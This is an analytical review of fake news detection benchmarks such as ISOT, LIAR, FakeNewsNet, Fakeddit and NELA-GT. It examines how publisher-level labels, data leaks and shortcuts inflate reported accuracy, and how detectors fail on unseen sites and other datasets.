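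Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to fact-checkers, who pick clickbait about celebrities. The words associated with reliable stories, such as "season" and "awards", suggest that E! Online also contributes, since it covers television and award shows. Either way, a model that learns this pattern is biased toward labeling a true story about Brad Pitt as fake.

About 75% of the articles in FakeNewsNet are real, so unless Zhou and colleagues balanced the classes for this test, a program that always answered "real" would have had an accuracy within 3 points of the word-count model's and 6 points of BERT's. The result is better evidence that BERT found little useful in the titles beyond their vocabulary than that either model detects fake news well.

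The counts that Shu and colleagues published show a stronger shortcut, which doesn't require reading the text. Of the 16,817 real GossipCop articles, 16,767 have images, but only 1,650 of the 5,323 fake ones do. Perhaps many fake articles survived only as archived copies without their pictures. A program that called every article with an image real and every other article fake would be right for 20,440 of the 22,140 articles, or 92%, compared with 76% for always answering "real". Researchers who test a detector that combines text and images on GossipCop should check that it does better than this rule.

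The real GossipCop articles have about 11 tweets per user, and the fake ones have about 2. In the PolitiFact half, the figures are 1.6 and 1.7. A small group of accounts that tweet everything E! Online publishes would produce this difference. A model like CSI, which learns from who shares what, could identify those accounts and appear to have learned something about trustworthy users.

Fakeddit labels each post according to which of 22 subreddits it came from. The subreddits labelled fake include one for headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion, one where people compete to edit a photograph in amusing ways, and two whose posts are written by bots. Those labelled true include "usnews" and "mildlyinteresting", a forum for ordinary photographs with accurate captions. Few of the people who post to these forums are trying to deceive anyone, so a detector trained on Fakeddit learns mostly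 to distinguish kinds of forum.

Nakamura and colleagues tried to keep the labels clean. They relied on the subreddits' moderators, dropped posts with a score below 1, and kept a subreddit only if ten randomly chosen posts all fitted its theme. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 150 posts by hand using the dataset's six detailed categories. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54), partly because some posts fit more than one category.

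When classifying Fakeddit posts as simply true or fake, Zhou and colleagues' logistic regression was 86.91% accurate using only the words in the titles, compared with 86.44% for the best BERT result Nakamura and colleagues had reported. The titles average only eight words, so BERT has little to use beyond the words themselves. The most predictive words included "psbattle", a tag from the photo-editing forum, and "colorized", but Nakamura and colleagues name both as examples of words they deleted from the titles for giving away the subreddit. Zhou and colleagues may have used titles from before this cleaning, which would have made their model's task easier. If so, the comparison with BERT is unfair, though 87% accuracy from word weights alone would still be a reason to distrust the uncleaned data.

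LIAR avoids this problem because PolitiFact's editors rated both the true and the false statements. Models also do worst on this dataset. Always choosing the most common of its six ratings gives 20.8% accuracy on the test set, and Wang's best text-only model, a convolutional network, got 27.0%. The gap between LIAR and ISOT has several causes, since LIAR's statements are short, about 18 words on average, and six ratings are harder to separate than two. But a gap is also what one would expect if much of the accuracy on other datasets came from differences between publishers.

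Each statement in LIAR comes with its speaker's record, which counts how many of the speaker's statements received each of the poor or middling ratings. The counts include the statement being classified, so a record with a single entry reveals that statement's label. Wang warns users to subtract the current label first, and a paper that reports high accuracy on LIAR with speaker histories should state that this was done.

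### Does a publisher's reputation predict whether an article is true?

Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a word-count classifier on about 20,000 articles from eight sources. An earlier team had labeled each article as satire, hoax, propaganda or trusted news according to its source. The classifier's F1 was 0.96 on articles held out during development and 0.75 on a test set from other websites. Torabi Asr and Taboada then ran it on articles that people had judged individually.

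The classifier's most frequent label for the 1,380 BuzzFeed articles was "hoax", whether the journalists had rated an article mostly true, mixed, mostly false or free of factual content. It labelled somewhat more of the mostly true articles "trusted" than of the mostly false ones, but the difference was negligible. It did better on the 145 Snopes articles that actually spread the rated claim, assigning "hoax" and "propaganda" mainly to the false and mostly false stories.

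Torabi Asr and Taboada's explanation is that the BuzzFeed articles are all about the election, while the Snopes articles cover many subjects. A classifier that has learned which topics disreputable sites tend to cover can classify articles on mixed topics but fails when they all share one. A third test supports this explanation. On 360 articles with matching topics, the classifier gave similar answers for satirical and genuine pieces. Its answers had a statistically significant relationship to the true labels in every test set, so reputation carries some information about truth, but too little to classify most articles correctly.

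That classifier used only eight sources, and a model trained on a much larger collection might generalize better. Kishi and colleagues tried this in 2026 with NELA-GT-2019. They left out outlets with mixed or missing ratings, which removed about half of the articles, and trained BERT on about 408,000 of the rest. On a collection from the data science site Kaggle, this model reached an F1 of 0.671, compared with 0.631 for a BERT model trained on the Kaggle data. On FakeNewsNet, it reached 0.600, well below the 0.768 of a model trained on that dataset.

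They also compared two ways of adding NELA-GT to a smaller training set. The first labeled each article with its outlet's rating. This raised the F1 on datasets other than the training set by 27 points on average, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the training set's own test data. The second used only the text, with virtual adversarial training. This method finds the small change to an input that would most alter the model's prediction and trains the model to make the same prediction despite the change, which requires no labels. It raised the F1 by 0.7 points on the training set's own test data, but often helped less than the ratings did on other datasets.

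Coarse labels seem useful for breadth. I would be more confident if the test sets had better labels, but ISOT's labels, and most of FakeNewsNet's, are assigned by site. A gain on this test data may only mean that one set of publisher ratings helps predict another. Running the same comparison on the BuzzFeed and Snopes articles would be a fairer test of whether the model learned anything about truth.

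### Which sites belong on the list?

Labeling articles by their source assumes that raters agree on which sites are disreputable. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) compares five lists of fake news sites that researchers had used. Together the lists name 1,884 sites, of which about half appear on only one list and 5.7% appear on all five.

Bozarth and colleagues also calculated the overlap of each pair of lists, as the number of sites on both divided by the number on either. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.48. These numbers exaggerate the disagreement, because the lists differ greatly in length. The lowest overlap is between the Daily Dot's list, with 175 sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check's, with 1,183. Even if the longer list contained every site on the shorter one, the overlap would be only 0.15. An overlap of 0.08 means that about 100 of the Daily Dot's 175 sites were on both lists.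 Much of the difference therefore comes from how far down the scale of quality and popularity each list goes. But the Daily Dot still called about 75 sites fake that Media Bias/Fact Check did not list as fake.

The choice of list can change a study's conclusions. Bozarth and colleagues took about a million tweets from the 2016 campaign that linked to news articles about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, and measured the share that linked to fake news sites. The share was under 3% with one combination of lists and over 40% with another. Most of the difference came from sites that publish both accurate and inaccurate stories. Without those sites, the share ranged from 1.3% to 20.1%.

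Other findings hardly depended on the list. With every combination of lists, the share of fake news rose during the general election campaign, and fake sites consistently gave more of their coverage to Clinton's emails than traditional outlets did. The choice of list for traditional outlets made little difference to any of the findings.

A detector's score is probably sensitive to the list used to label outlets, since the list determines both what the model learns and what counts as a correct answer. Kishi and colleagues, like others before them, leave out mixed sites, which are the hardest to classify. After this filtering, 22% of the articles in NELA-GT-2019 came from unreliable outlets, compared with 52% in NELA-GT-2020. The number of outlets doubled between the two editions, so the increase probably reflects the choice of sources more than any change in the news.

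### What can researchers still get?

Text is the easiest part of a dataset to obtain. The ISOT lab offers its articles for download, Wang released LIAR as a single file, and Nakamura and colleagues put Fakeddit on GitHub. The survey *Fake News Detection* (2026) maintains a list of public datasets there too. But public datasets can become unavailable. Kishi and colleagues note that the Kaggle collection they used is no longer public, and a reader commented on a discussion page for *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) that its download record had been withdrawn without explanation.

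Copyright also limits what researchers can share. In NELA-GT-2022, Gruppi and colleagues replaced 7 words in every 100 with the symbol "@" to keep people from using the dataset to read the news for free. In articles of fewer than 200 words, they replaced 5 in every 20, a quarter of the text. The short articles will be considerably harder to classify for a model that depends on exact phrasing or word order.

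FakeNewsNet is more fragile, because Shu and colleagues distribute only web addresses and tweet identifiers, and each user has to collect the contents again. Shu and colleagues originally had the text of 22,589 articles. Kishi and colleagues worked with 18,018, about a fifth fewer, perhaps because pages had vanished in the meantime. Fake news sites are especially short-lived. When Bozarth and colleagues tried to visit the sites on PolitiFact's list, 69% were no longer active. FakeNewsNet also has publication times for only 13,140 of its 23,196 articles, so training on older articles and testing on newer ones means losing over 40% of the data.

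The tweets are the hardest part to recover. Twitter's rules stopped Shu and colleagues from sharing them directly, so their software downloads them through the platform's interface, using the researcher's credentials. It can't retrieve posts that users have deleted, and it works only while the platform allows this access. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2026), in *From Veracity to Diffusion*, note that such restrictions increasingly make results harder to reproduce. The Twitter rumour set has the same problem.

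Some social media data are still available as files. *PHEME dataset of rumours and non-rumours* (Zubiaga, Wong Sak Hoi and colleagues, 2016) is a 25.5-megabyte archive of Twitter material from five breaking news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash, with 1,972 rumours and 3,830 non-rumours. Its two folders separate rumours from other posts, and a rumour can turn out to be true, so it doesn't replace a set of stories labelled true or false. Researchers without an old copy of the data used for models like CSI and dEFEND can't repeat the original experiments exactly, and a new model's score on the surviving posts isn't comparable with the published scores.

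## Do the models recognise false news or particular publishers?

Most fake news datasets take their real articles from one group of publishers and their fake articles from another. Suppose the real ones are wire reports and the fake ones come from websites that invent stories. A rule that judges whether a story is true sorts this dataset correctly, and so does a rule that judges whether the text reads like wire copy. The two rules disagree only on articles that the dataset doesn't contain:

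| Article | In the dataset? | Rule about truth | Rule about house style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, wire style | yes | real | real |
| False, website style | yes | fake | fake |
| False, wire style | no | fake | real |
| True, website style | no | real | fake |

Both rules have the same loss on the training articles, so nothing in training favours the rule about truth. Verma calls this an identifiability problem, which more data of the same kind won't solve. The network learns whichever rule is easier to extract from the words, and that is house style by a wide margin, since a network that has only the text can't check how many clinics a ministry closed.

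Site-level labels make models more likely to rely on style, because these labels mark a disreputable site's true reports (the last row of the table) as fake.

Verma also makes the argument in terms of information, representing an article as a pair (s, c), where s is everything about the text that comes from its publisher and c is the content that bears on its truth. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much s reveals about the label y, and it is much larger in the benchmark than in news at large. In the ISOT dataset, all real articles come from Reuters and all fake ones from elsewhere, so the publisher determines the label and I(s; y) is almost exactly one bit, the maximum for a binary label.

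A model that relies on patterns specific to a publisher is using a shortcut. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) warned that publisher labels could lead models to learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news.

One direct way to test how readily models rely on shortcuts is to plant one in the training data. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the items of 16 misinformation datasets in simple or complex vocabulary. In the training data each label was paired with one kind of vocabulary, and in the test data the pairing was reversed. DeBERTa, a transformer of the BERT family, averaged 80.2% accuracy on the ordinary data but only 6.4% on the reversed data. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was following the vocabulary almost every time.

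Naturally occurring shortcuts have less consistent effects. In another test, Wan and colleagues left the texts unchanged but split them so that the link between emotional tone and label in the training set was reversed in the test set. Accuracy on the PHEME rumours fell from 89.7% to 31.0%, but on several other datasets it hardly changed. How much a shortcut lowers accuracy depends on the dataset, which is a reason to examine the popular ones individually.

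### Three leaks in ISOT

Papers that use ISOT routinely report scores above 0.98. Verma's audit first tests how much of this performance comes from giveaways that a researcher could delete. It mainly uses logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, a model simple enough that the weight of every term can be read directly.

ISOT has a subject field. Real articles have only the values "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". A classifier given only this field has an F1 of 1.000. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which presents another detector, describes the subjects as no use for distinguishing the classes, although its lists of subjects for the two classes have no entry in common.

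The credit "(Reuters)" is a second leak, since it appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. *FakeSwarm* does remove this one, to make the data "as objective and unbiased as possible". The dataset also contains 6,251 duplicates, 6,026 of them among the fake articles. In a random split that leaves the duplicates in, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also occur word for word in the training set, so a model can classify them correctly by memorising the training articles.

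| What the classifier gets | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and text without "Reuters" | 0.9886 |
| Title and text without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and text without either | 0.9814 |

Removing all three leaks almost triples the shortfall from a perfect score, but an F1 of 0.98 is still implausibly high for a program that can't check facts. The obvious leaks are worth removing, but they explain very little of the high score.

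The remaining signal is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. Verma deleted the 100 single words with the strongest weights and retrained the classifier, which still reached an F1 of 0.960. Deleting the top 1,000 gave 0.926. Changing the vocabulary size from 5,000 terms to 175,406 makes almost no difference. With 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, the classifier reaches an F1 of 0.933, and with 135 it reaches 0.680. In a check on the audit's procedure, randomly shuffling the labels reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

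None of this proves that the classifier ignores truth, because if people who invent stories wrote distinctively, that difference would also be quick to learn and hard to delete. The words themselves are better evidence. The strongest signs of a real article include "said" and weekday names, and those of a fake one include "video", "featured image" and "getty images". Reuters attributes its quotations and dates events by weekday, while websites embed videos and credit their photographs. These habits come from editorial routine and publishing software, so a Reuters report with a false figure would have all the marks of a real article.

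### The same dataset with new topics

A random split can't expose any of this, because the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets. For a harder test, Verma trained on Reuters' political news and three of the fake-news subjects, then tested on Reuters' world news and the other three fake-news subjects. Verma also added DistilBERT, a small transformer, to see whether a more capable model would learn something better than style. The linear model in this comparison is the best of the four that Verma tried.

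Only 12% of the articles in the new test set are fake, compared with 46% in the random split. To separate the effect of this scarcity from a real loss of ability to detect fake news, Verma randomly discarded real articles until 46% of the remainder were fake, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the F1 scores.

| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
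|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on validation articles | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9992 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on the test set | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1 with fakes at 46% | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear model's F1 falls by 18.4 points, of which 13.6 come from the scarcity of fakes and 4.8 are a real loss. Verma also counts the whole 5.2-point fall in average precision as real because average precision needs no threshold, but it depends on the base rate, so part of that fall comes from the scarcity too. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and it falls by 1.2 points, which is a real but modest loss of ability. The model put about one in 2,000 pairs of a fake and a real article in the wrong order in the random split, and about one in 80 on new topics.

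DistilBERT's performance dropped much more on the new topics, where it flagged nearly all of the fake articles but also about 77% of the real ones. Fakes again make up 46% of the articles, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.63, not far below DistilBERT's 0.69. Its ranking of the articles held up better than its classifications, and the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80 on the test set. But choosing that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which someone deploying a detector wouldn't have.

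The validation scores did not reveal the poor test performance, because the validation articles came from the old topics. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, slightly higher than in the random split. When Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, validation F1 stayed near 1 while test F1 averaged 0.26. DistilBERT's average precision varied considerably between seeds, but even its best (0.923) was below the linear model's.

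Choosing between these two models by their random-split results would favour DistilBERT, which does worse on new topics. Verma concludes that added capacity exploits the shortcut more efficiently. That may well be right, but the evidence comes from one small transformer, trained with one recipe and no tuning. The two models also got different inputs. The linear model got only letters, while DistilBERT's text kept its punctuation and digits. Verma argues that this favours DistilBERT and so can't explain its collapse. But punctuation is part of house style, and DistilBERT may have relied on those extra cues. Running it on the letters-only text would show whether it did.

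The topic test has a more basic limit because Reuters articles appear in both its training and test data. ISOT can't provide a source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both, because all its real articles come from Reuters. The audit's chronological split has the same weakness. Both models kept an average precision above 0.99 on it, as one would expect if Reuters' house style barely changed between 2016 and 2017.

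### From ISOT to LIAR

In the audit's last experiment, Verma trained models on all 38,826 deduplicated ISOT articles and tested them on LIAR's 1,267 test statements, counting PolitiFact's three lowest ratings as fake. The ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best linear model and 0.57 for DistilBERT, where random guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement real, which gives 56% accuracy.

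So training on ISOT doesn't give a model a general ability to judge truth. The result is weaker evidence that shortcuts caused the failure, because, as Verma acknowledges, the test changed both the source and the type of text, from articles to short claims. ISOT's articles average 415 words and LIAR's statements average 18.

LIAR is also nearly hopeless for any model that has only the text. Wang's models, trained on LIAR, did only slightly better than always choosing the most common rating. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had experts read samples from 29 datasets of claims and mark the claims that were too vague or incomplete to check. LIAR is among the many datasets in which more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to assess even with a web search. A classifier that had learned something useful about full-length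 articles could still have scored near chance on LIAR. A collection of articles from other publishers would be a fairer test.

### Sites the model has never met

NELA-GT-2018 makes such a test possible because it covers 194 outlets. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare two ways of splitting the same data. The first was the usual random split of articles. The second divided the outlets at random into separate groups and kept all of an outlet's articles in its group. They repeated the second split five times. Real and fake articles were equally common throughout, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

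As a control, they also shuffled the labels among the sites in the random split, so that a respected newspaper might be labelled "unreliable", and retrained the models. The shuffled labels don't reflect reliability, so a model can predict the label of a new article only by recognising the article's site. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five divisions in brackets.

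| Model | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45 | 67.18 (4.13) | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22 | 70.40 (4.28) | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa, title and text | 96.94 | 80.36 (11.91) | 95.04 |

RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT, reaches 95.04% accuracy on meaningless labels, so its 96.94% on the true labels doesn't require any knowledge of what makes news unreliable. This control shows only that RoBERTa can memorise sites, and it might still learn a better rule when the labels follow one. However, its accuracy falls by 16.6 points on unseen sites, so a large part of the original score depended on having seen the sites before.

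Accuracy doesn't fall to 50%, however, because something RoBERTa learned from one set of unreliable sites carries over to others, perhaps a shared tone of outrage or shared topics. This is more general than recognising a particular publisher, but it isn't recognising false news. The test labels are ratings of whole sites, so the 80% measures how often RoBERTa recognises the kind of site an article comes from.

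The standard deviation of 11.91 matters as much as the average. The runs differ in how the sites were divided, and the best run was above 90% while the worst was below 60%. With only five runs, the average itself is uncertain by about 5 points (11.91/√5), with a rough 95% interval of 66% to 95%. Thousands of test articles don't help much, because a model tends to get most of a site's articles right or most of them wrong, so the number of sites is closer to the true sample size. A researcher who tried a single division could have published 90% or 60% for the same model, so a difference of two or three points between two detectors on one division is not evidence that either is better.

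Zhou and colleagues suspected that the spread comes from how closely the new sites resemble the old ones. For each unseen site, they computed

similarity = (distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label) / (distance to the nearest training site with the same label),

using the vectors that RoBERTa produces for the articles. A high value means that the site's closest relative in the training data has the right label. The ten sites that RoBERTa classified best had an average of 11.59, and the ten it classified worst had 5.79. Three other ways of measuring distance gave the same ordering.

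The explanation is plausible, but the measurement is partly circular. The vectors come from the same network that makes the predictions, and training pulls articles with the same label together in that space. A site that the network classifies correctly will therefore tend to lie near training sites with its own label, whatever the reason. Vectors from a model not trained on the labels would make a cleaner test. If the explanation is right, accuracy in deployment could be at the low end of the range, because new disreputable sites may not resemble old ones.

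*Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other BERT-based models. On NELA and a second collection, every model was significantly worse at labelling articles from unseen publishers than at labelling later articles.

The drop in performance on unseen publishers is milder in a larger, cleaner collection. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, merged the NELA editions for 2017 to 2022, relabelled the publishers, removed duplicates and masked outlets' mentions of themselves. This left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. DeBERTa's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.48 on new articles from known publishers and 0.37 on articles from unseen publishers.

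Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the same model to name the publisher of each article, and it reached only 0.18. They conclude that recognising publishers can't fully explain how well the model predicts reliability. This qualifies the shuffled-label result, but naming one of 488 publishers is much harder than recognising that an article comes from one of a few dozen similar sites, which would be enough to predict the label. They also kept most of DeBERTa's weights fixed, which leaves it less room to memorise than a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, and their model was much less accurate.

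Their most useful experiment varied the number of publishers. When they kept only the most prolific publisher in each category (reliable, questionable, conspiracy and satire), hundreds of thousands of training articles remained, but the performance gap between known and unseen publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5. The gap narrowed again as they added the second and third most prolific publishers. By this measure, ISOT is close to the worst case because it has only one publisher of real news. 3HAN also uses few publishers, with 28 sites, and its 96.77% comes from a random split.

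### Shortcuts in who shares a story

Models that use readers' behaviour also have this problem. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) examines Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Each contains many posts about a few large events, so a random split puts posts about the same event in both the training and test sets. A model can then learn that posts containing a certain name are false, which holds in the test set but not for other events.

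In Twitter16, the labels are also linked to the collection each post originally came from. The collections differ in how their posts spread, and the study's experiments indicate that propagation models can exploit this. A graph network such as Bi-GCN, which scored 0.88 on Twitter16, may therefore owe part of its accuracy to how researchers gathered the tweets. The posting date alone is also a strong clue. Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which encode roughly when it was posted. It predicted the labels of Twitter15 and Twitter16 so well that they advise against using either dataset without explicitly addressing the problem.

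### Checks that cost almost nothing

Researchers can find many of these faults before they train a large model. Verma's whole linear study took about twelve minutes on one processor. The table combines checks from Verma, Zhou and colleagues, and Thibault and colleagues.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the metadata alone | A high score without any text | Cues in the wording |
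| Train a word-count model and list its heaviest words | It comes close to the large model, or the words are names and formatting | Cues that depend on word order |
| Train on 1–2% of the articles | The score is already near its final value | Shortcuts that take many examples to learn |
| Count test articles that also occur in the training set | More than a handful | Rewritten or partly copied stories |
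| Predict the label from the date | Clearly better than guessing | Everything unrelated to time |
| Shuffle the labels among publishers | The score hardly drops | Whether the model uses its ability to recognise publishers |

Thibault and colleagues ran a version of the word-count check on the datasets of claims and longer texts in their collection, using only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. They left out datasets that contain only tweet identifiers or only one label. Six of the nine datasets of longer texts failed, including ISOT, which also failed the check on dates. Among the datasets of short claims, they flag TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets in which nearly every tweet that mentions a politician other than Trump is labelled "false". LIAR passed the word check. Thibault and colleagues want every paper on detection to include such an audit of its data, which they call Evaluation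 Quality Assurance.

Passing all six checks doesn't show that a model recognises false news, because the checks find only particular faults. A source-disjoint split is still necessary, and it also matches the practical task better. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a platform can handle sites it already knows by keeping a list, so a detector is useful only for sites that aren't on the list. Their runs varied so much that one such split isn't enough. A paper should report the average and spread over several splits, and compare detectors on the same splits.

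### Changing the data

Some researchers try to fix the training instead. Wan and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the training texts, summarise their factual content and neutralise their tone, so that surface features varied while the label stayed the same. This made the five detectors they tested more robust against planted shortcuts on all 16 datasets. The approach is sensible, but it only addresses features that someone thought to vary. Zhou and colleagues tried training a model to directly reduce the distances between sites, but in preliminary tests it did no better than ordinary models.

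Given the identification argument, a more thorough remedy would be to fill the empty rows of the table at the start of this section with true and false items from the same publisher. House style would then reveal nothing about the label. Verma proposes using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected. These are written in the outlet's own style, but they are scarce, and most are presumably honest mistakes, which many definitions of fake news exclude.

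Other researchers have had false versions written for their datasets. *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017) presents a dataset in which crowd workers wrote the fake items, along with guidelines for keeping length and writing style similar in both classes. Verhoeven and colleagues object that a model can still learn to tell the original journalists from the people who rewrote their work, instead of learning to recognise false news.

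Testing a model on original and lightly edited articles from the same publisher largely prevents it from succeeding by recognising the publisher. *SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, tests a 2021 network with convolutional and recurrent layers that scores 99.5% on ISOT. The test used 100 recent excerpts each from Reuters and The New York Times, half of them edited to change names, negate verbs or alter figures. Accuracy was about 50% on both sets. According to the detailed error rates, the network called every unedited Reuters excerpt fake, but it had called 73% of the Reuters excerpts real before the editing. These results contradict each other, so the test should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

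In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) altered New York Times articles by inserting or deleting "not" and "no" in a few places, using a language model to choose insertions that read naturally. They then fine-tuned Grover, a large network built to detect machine-written news, on the originals and the altered copies. It was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% with ten. The same network recognised a single machine-written sentence in a human article with 95% accuracy, so it could detect small differences in style, but the altered articles differed very little in style from the originals.

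These altered articles are harder to detect than most fake news in circulation, which is often entirely invented and written in a distinctive style. A detector could therefore fail this test and still catch much of that news. But the test isolates the ability to recognise false content, which a fake news detector is supposed to have.

In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues had Grover's text generator add an answer to a question about a CNN article, and labelled the result by whether the answer was correct. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.71, partly because false answers tended to be longer. A volunteer who judged about 100 examples from the text alone got 0.68, and another who could look things up got 0.84.

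## Do detectors carry over to other topics, years and datasets?

A source-disjoint split changes only the publishers, but a detector in use will also meet new subjects, other kinds of text and later events. Researchers usually check for this with a cross-dataset test, training a model on one dataset and testing it on another that somebody else collected. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) counts a 2019 paper by Janicka, Pszona and Wawer among the first to do this systematically. The 2019 paper covered five classic classifiers and four datasets, and found that performance could fall by more than 20% when the test articles came from a different dataset.

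### Ten datasets and four ways to train

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test, with 12 approaches and 10 English datasets. Nine of the approaches learn from labelled items. These are three classifiers that use discounted word counts, three networks trained from scratch, the fine-tuned transformers BERT and DeBERTa, and MERMAID, the mixture of experts. The other three are prompted language models, whose scores hardly depend on the training set, though their pretraining data may have included some of the test items.

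The researchers reduced every label to fake or real, gave the models only text, and trained them in four ways:

- on 60% of a dataset, with another 20% of the same dataset for testing;
- on one whole dataset, with each of the other nine for testing, which makes 90 pairs;
- on a mixture of 100 fake and 100 real items from every dataset, with the rest for testing;
- on nine datasets at once, with the tenth for testing.

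The table gives the median F1 for the first three designs. A score near 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve.

| Model | Same dataset | Another dataset | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (word counts) | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional network | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
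| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CNN-BERT | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| MERMAID | not tested | not tested | 0.67 |

DeBERTa is the best of these models on the dataset it was trained on, but it barely beats naive Bayes on another. The networks trained from scratch lose less only because their scores were already low. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that these networks overfitted quickly and suspect that they needed more data and a wider search for good settings. The networks' scores of about 0.50 are therefore weak evidence about how well such networks could transfer.

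CNN-BERT, Dell'Oglio and colleagues' copy of the 2021 detector FakeBERT, puts convolutional layers on top of BERT's word vectors. FakeBERT had scored about 0.98 on a Kaggle dataset that they could not identify. Their copy scored 0.99 on ISOT but 0.50 on a set of celebrity stories, and logistic regression on word counts beat it on seven of the ten datasets. A high score on one easy dataset was a poor guide to how good the design is.

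More training data did not help by itself. DeBERTa trained on ISOT's 44,271 articles averaged an F1 of 0.47 on the other datasets about broad topics. Trained on the 500 celebrity stories, it averaged 0.68.

Kishi and colleagues also trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake. The model had an accuracy of 0.285 and an F1 of 0.224, averaged over the two classes. Calling every article fake would give about 0.25 and 0.20. These results suggest that the model may have learned to expect real news to read like Reuters, which almost nothing in FakeNewsNet does.

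### Two hundred examples against tens of thousands

The results for individual datasets show how much depends on having seen a few items from the right place.

| Dataset | Subject | Items | DeBERTa, same dataset | DeBERTa, mixture | DeBERTa, other nine | MERMAID, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | gossip | 500 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Cidii | Islamic issues | 722 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
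| FakeVsSatire | politics | 486 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Fakes | war in Syria | 804 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Horne | politics | 326 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Infodemic | Covid-19 | 10,557 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ISOT | mixed | 44,271 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| LIAR-PLUS | politics | 12,784 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| NDF | Notre-Dame fire | 554 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
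| Politifact | politics | 504 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

DeBERTa scored 0.94 on the rest of Cidii when 200 of its 2,000 training items came from that dataset. It scored 0.44 when it was trained on tens of thousands of items from the other nine datasets and none from Cidii. The model may have learned from the 200 items what false claims about Islam look like, or only quirks of how the dataset was assembled, and the experiment doesn't show which.

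DeBERTa's 0.83 on ISOT is the best result for a dataset it had not trained on, but ISOT scores may overstate how well a model generalizes if it has trained on a variety of publishers. Kishi and colleagues' BERT, trained only on NELA-GT-2019 with outlet ratings, reached 0.961 on ISOT but 0.600 on FakeNewsNet. ISOT requires a model to tell Reuters from websites that invent stories, which is easy if it has seen many outlets of both kinds.

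Small test sets make some of the other figures uncertain. The Horne test set has about 65 articles. DeBERTa's 0.95 there comes from one run, and its average over five runs was 0.89.

The published scores for the fourth design also seem to contain a mistake. BERT has the same scores as logistic regression on all ten datasets, and the support vector machine has the same scores as the bidirectional LSTM. Models this different are unlikely to match to the second decimal every time, so somebody probably copied the wrong rows. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the experiment without the two datasets that contain satire, and there the scores of BERT and logistic regression differ, though both have a median of about 0.52. Correcting the mistake would therefore probably not reveal a model that transfers well.

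### Topic, genre, source or the meaning of "fake"?

Dell'Oglio and colleagues treat each dataset as a separate domain. The topic, genre, publishers, period and labelling rules all change at once between datasets, and the researchers state that their design can't isolate the effect of any one of these. They also group the datasets in two ways, separating those on broad topics from those on a single subject or event, and collections of articles from those that contain posts or short claims.

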